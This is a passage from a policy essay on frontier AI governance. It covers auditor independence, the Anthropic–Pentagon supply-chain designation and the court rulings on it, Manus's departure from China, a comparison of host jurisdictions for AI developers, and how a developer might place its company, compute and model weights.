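Most of these remedies would not help with the audit that Calder promised, because that audit has no legal basis. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want auditors to have no ownership ties to the developer, no significant business with it and no conditional payment from it, and to control what they publish. Developers should also bring in several organisations and let the public see where they disagree. The condition most relevant to partial answers is that auditors should disclose what access they had. Readers could then see, for example, that Calder had allowed its auditor only 18 days of logs.

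Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

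The fear is reasonable, but the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. If employees watch the evaluators, they can also see what the evaluators are worried about. In the EU, the Commission can instead make a developer switch off its logging of an evaluation. In return, the experts the Commission appoints must keep business secrets and maintain security protocols for as long as they serve.

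Giving auditors deep access creates a security risk even if they are honest. Brundage and colleagues warn that it could expose valuable or nationally sensitive material to leaks, theft or sabotage. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* gives the same reason for caution about access to model weights and training systems, but notes that auditors can't offer assurance about the model itself without technical access. Calder could reasonably insist that auditors work on its own secure machines. It would have a weaker case for hiding its list of incidents, which auditors can read without access to the weights.

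Some auditors also face political criticism for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded a good deal of work on the dangers of AI, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). An auditor with such ties might exaggerate a danger, just as one who depends on Calder for income might play it down. Using several auditors with different backers would help with both problems, but Desai warns that if assessments become too expensive, smaller developers will go without them.

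## Where should a developer place its company, compute and weights?

Calder's owners and the public want different things from its location. The owners want chips, cheap power, customers and a government that leaves them alone. The public needs a legal authority that can examine a dangerous model. But the public also benefits if a developer can refuse some demands, because a government could use a powerful model to watch its critics. Whether a move abroad is good for the public therefore depends on which government the developer is avoiding and what that government wants.

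### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best argument for keeping assets beyond one government's power comes from a dispute over military use of Anthropic's model, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

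On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March, Hegseth made the designation formal under two laws.

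The government's argument starts from the fact that an AI supplier keeps influencing its models after the sale, because it trains every new version. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter the model's weights and safeguards, and that its conduct raised doubts about whether it would make the software stop working. He cited an executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad, which Anthropic suggested was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). There is also a democratic argument that elected leaders should decide how an army fights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but he wouldn't supply Claude for the two uses.

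Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and got opposite results.

| Issue | California court, 27 August 2026 | Washington appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute | A broader supply-chain law of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No. It had no access to Claude once the department had installed it. | Yes. It shapes each new version, and its motives don't matter. |
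| Did the government punish its speech? | Yes | No. It acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No. The need for speed allowed the department to hear it afterwards. |
| Result | Judge set the designation aside | Designation stands |

The two courts can both be right about the statutes, since the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute. They disagree over retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's ruling, thought the 2018 law covered only deliberate and deceptive sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from an industry association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling makes ordinary contract terms risky for any company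 that sells to the military.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. A victory might come too late for Anthropic to win back its Pentagon work. The judges refused in April to pause the designation, and by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI workload away from Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

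A second order came during the lawsuits. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government told it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic couldn't screen its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Mishcon de Reya, *Who pulls the plug*, 2026). The government gave no details of the security concern in its letter. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it thought other public models offered the same capability. By November it was offering a newer version, Fable 5.2.

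### Would a move have protected Anthropic?

No frontier developer has moved abroad during such a dispute, so any answer is an inference from the law and the facts of the case. Moving would not have saved the Pentagon contract, since no government has to buy from a supplier it doesn't trust. The California court also accepted that the department was free to choose its AI supplier.

Anthropic might have done worse in court if it had been a foreign company. Judge Rita Lin ruled for it partly because the government had violated its First Amendment right to free speech. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no such right. A foreign supplier would also have looked more like the hostile outsiders Congress had in mind when it passed the supply-chain laws.

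Hegseth's other threat, to make Anthropic supply an unrestricted Claude, is a better reason to move. To carry it out, he would have needed power over the people and machines that produce Claude. If the researchers, managers, weights and chips had all been in Britain, he could have stopped buying from Anthropic but couldn't easily have made it work for him. Anthropic would have had to move almost the whole company to get that protection. A London subsidiary with a copy of the weights would not have been enough while the managers stayed in San Francisco.

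The subsidiary would not have helped with the June order either, because that order covered access from outside the United States. A wholly foreign developer would probably not have been subject to the order, but would still have faced American conditions on its chips.

British officials worked on proposals to attract more of Anthropic's business through a larger London office and a second stock market listing, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*. Anthropic did expand in London, and *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (Shehadi, 2026) reported that the move could be a "political signal" to Washington. A credible option to leave might make a government more careful, even if the company never uses it. But Anthropic's head office is still in San Francisco.

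European law wouldn't necessarily give a developer more support in the same dispute. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European developer that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract.

### The case against moving

An offshore structure that protects a developer from abusive orders also protects it from safety inspectors. If Calder moved its staff, weights and chips to a country with no inspection law and stopped selling in Europe, it could refuse a demand to spy on dissidents, but it could also refuse to explain why its model broke into another company's computers.

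Moving also increases the risk of theft. Each new site needs guards, vetted staff and people who can detect a skilled intruder, because a thief needs only one poorly protected copy. A small host country may not have an intelligence service that can stop a larger state's spies. The host government may also want the weights for itself, and its police could give engineers unlimited time with the machines.

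The new host's government may also face fewer legal limits than the government of the country the developer left. In California, the government had to show the judge its reasons for the designation, which amounted to a four-page memorandum. It also backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after installation. Anthropic could publish its objections throughout. A developer in a dispute with an authoritarian government might get no public hearing, and its managers could be imprisoned before it found a lawyer willing to take the case.

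A developer may still be right to leave its home country, but its owners have to compare the new host's conduct with their own government's, including how each might behave under a different leader in ten years.

### Manus leaves China

One AI company moved out of China, but the Chinese government still took action against it. The start-up Butterfly Effect, founded in 2022, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an agent that browses the web and writes reports. That summer it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

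Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. The Chinese authorities soon opened an investigation, and in spring 2026 they blocked the deal on national security grounds. Meta said it had fully complied with the law (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). But by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026).

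In August, Manus told users that it would become independent again and delete some of the data they had created since the sale. Affected users had until 23 August to save their work. Manus attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" but didn't name a country. The original founders were back in charge by early September, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Ownership remained unsettled, and China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions discussions about the Chinese company Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

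China had no power to enforce its order in Singapore or California, yet both companies obeyed, probably because they had a lot to lose in China. The founders had built their business there and probably still had personal ties, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. Neither company has said what it feared, so these motives are inferred.

China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls the result a "rare unwinding", so it may not be typical. Manus had also built its agent on other companies' models and had no frontier weights or huge data centres to move. A government would probably fight harder to keep a company that had them. The move might have succeeded if Manus had not sold itself to an American company, since China let it operate from Singapore for months before the sale. The most useful lesson for a developer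 is that a company that leaves may still need the tolerance of the government it left when it wants to sell itself.

### Seven places on the same tests

The two tables below compare the places a developer might consider. The entries are judgements based on each place's laws and the recent conduct of its authorities, and local lawyers could dispute the wording.

| Place | Courts | Secret orders | Inspection of AI models | Help for other governments |
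|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Can overrule the president but often defer on security | Broad powers, some open to challenge | Mostly documents or voluntary tests | Many treaties; direct orders from Britain and Australia |
| European Union | Independent in most member states | Vary by country, within European human rights law | Compulsory, up to weights and source code | Direct orders between most members |
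| Britain | Independent but can't strike down an Act of Parliament | Broad powers with strict secrecy | Voluntary tests | Many treaties; direct orders from the United States |
| Switzerland | Independent but can't strike down federal statutes | Judges approve most surveillance; new rules in dispute | No dedicated law | Swiss authorities handle requests |
| Singapore | Well regarded in business cases; government has wide security powers | Few outside checks | No dedicated law | Treaties and case-by-case help |
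| United Arab Emirates | Rulers have great influence; separate business courts in some zones | Few public limits | No dedicated law | Depends heavily on relations between governments |
| British Virgin Islands | Independent, with final appeal to judges in London | Little demand from the islands' own government | No dedicated law | Treaties that Britain has extended to the islands |

| Place | Supply of leading chips | Power for a one-gigawatt site | Physical security |
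|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No export licence needed | Available, though connections can be slow | Strong |
| European Union | No licence in practice at present | Uneven and often expensive | Strong in most members |
| Britain | No licence in practice at present | Expensive, with long waits for connections | Strong |
| Switzerland | No licence in practice at present | Very hard to supply | Strong |
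| Singapore | No licence in practice at present | Very hard to supply | Strong, but all sites are close together |
| United Arab Emirates | Licence or exemption from Washington | Plentiful, with a site under construction | Exposed to threats from Iran |
| British Virgin Islands | Irrelevant without power | Impossible | Small police force and severe hurricanes |

Limited electricity makes Switzerland and Singapore less attractive than they otherwise look. A one-gigawatt site uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year. Each country uses a little under 60 terawatt-hours a year, so one site would add about 15% to national demand. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because they used so much land and power. Either country could host a company's managers, a small computing site or a backup of its weights, but probably not its main training runs.

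Secret orders are a bigger problem in Britain than its reputation might suggest. In January 2025, the government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted cloud backups. The law forbade Apple to confirm this, but newspapers found out, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British users. In the United States, the FBI can also demand some customer records without a judge's approval and order the company to keep quiet, although the company can challenge that secrecy order in court.

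The courts of the British Virgin Islands are better than the islands' image as a tax haven implies. They hear large international business disputes, and a panel of senior judges in London decides final appeals. But an AI developer would have nothing there for the courts to protect. The islands use only a few tens of megawatts of electricity, too little to run a large AI data centre, so the developer's weights, chips and researchers would all be in places where other courts have authority.

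A developer's owner and the public would score a host country's treaty links in opposite ways. An owner who fears foreign prosecutors would like a host with few treaties, such as the Emirates. For the public, few treaties would mean that evidence of a serious accident might never leave the country. The two would be similarly divided over inspection law, although a developer that wants hospitals and banks to trust its model may benefit from an inspector it can't control.

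### Could a data embassy protect a model?

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, where the host country gives another state's data legal protection similar to an embassy's. Estonia opened the best-known example in Luxembourg. It had suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007 and wanted a copy of its essential records, such as its population and land registers, somewhere an invader couldn't reach. Under a 2017 treaty, Luxembourg's officials can't search or seize the equipment, or enter the space without Estonia's permission. Monaco later made a similar agreement with Luxembourg.

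These treaties protect a state's own records but don't cover a private company's weights, and a company can't sign a treaty. A friendly government could store a copy of a developer's weights among its official data, but the government would then hold the weights, which could be what the developer feared.

A Bahraini law from 2018 comes closer. It lets foreign customers' data in Bahraini data centres remain under the law of the customer's home country. Customers can be companies, so the law might cover model weights, though this seems untested. The law is a poor way to escape the home government, because that government's law still applies. Calder could make its parent company the customer and try to claim the law of the British Virgin Islands, but that wouldn't protect its researchers from an order in California.

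In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft law with several kinds of protected data centre. One would have let cloud companies store private customers' content under the law of a chosen foreign country. All such arrangements depend on the host country keeping its promise. Estonia can retaliate diplomatically if Luxembourg breaks the treaty protecting Estonia's data centre there, whereas a company would have to sue the host country, probably in that country's own courts.

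### What should a developer choose?

The arrangement below is for a developer that wants protection from abuse of power and is willing to accept lawful inspection. It is an inference from the cases of Telegram, Anthropic, Manus and the others, and no company has tried all of it.

The company should have its legal seat where its managers and researchers already work, as long as the courts there can overrule the government. Registering elsewhere would give a second government a claim on the company without ending the first one's. For a developer in San Francisco, this means staying American. Anthropic has lost one case and won another, but in both it could see the government's reasons and answer them in public. A developer in Paris has a similar reason to stay in France.

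A developer will have to put most of its compute where there are chips and power, which at present usually means the United States. It would be sensible to have a second site, large enough to keep essential customers running, in another country with independent courts. It would help after a fire, a war or an unlawful raid by the first site's host government. It would do little against the developer's home government, which can order the managers to shut down both sites.

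The developer should keep few copies of its weights and encrypt them at every site. Head office staff would control the keys, and the weights would be readable only inside protected hardware while the model runs. A government that wanted the model would then normally have to send the company an order that a judge could review, instead of raiding a data centre. Unlike Telegram's split keys, this encryption is meant to make governments go to one court, and it leaves the company able to comply.

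Inspection works better if the developer prepares for it. It could set up secure machines on which examiners can test the model, and give a manager in each main market enough authority to answer them. It could also publish a fingerprint of each version, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if they are altered, so that examiners can check they are testing the version customers use. The developer should publish how many government demands it receives and refuses, as far as the law allows, because secret orders are the hardest for a court or the public to control.

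Secure machines and cooperative managers would make an abusive government's work easier. The developer can reduce this risk by giving examiners a way to test the model without copying it or putting it to use, and by challenging any order that goes further. It can also avoid depending on one government for much of its income. A designation like Anthropic's does less damage to a company that sells little to the military or its contractors, wherever that company is based.

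Leaving would be reasonable if the home courts could no longer overrule the government, or if the government ignored their rulings. The developer would need to move its managers, researchers, weights and compute together, before the government restricted their departure. It should choose a country that can inspect it. Moving from the United States to the EU would put a developer under stronger inspection powers, so the public would lose little oversight. Moving to the Emirates would put it under weaker courts, and the US government would still control its chips.

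A legislator acting for the public would also require that at least one government besides the home government be able to inspect the model, a condition few developers would choose for themselves. A home government may want the model for its own army and overlook its dangers. The EU's rules already provide this second check for American models sold in Europe, but not for those that developers use only internally or sell only to the Pentagon.

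An offshore seat alone provides almost none of this. If Calder's only tie to the British Virgin Islands is its parent's registration, a judge there can't stop a raid in Norway, free a researcher arrested in California or make the Pentagon renew a contract. The islands also have no inspector to examine the model for the public. The seat may save Calder some tax and make a European fine harder to collect, but those benefits go to its owners.
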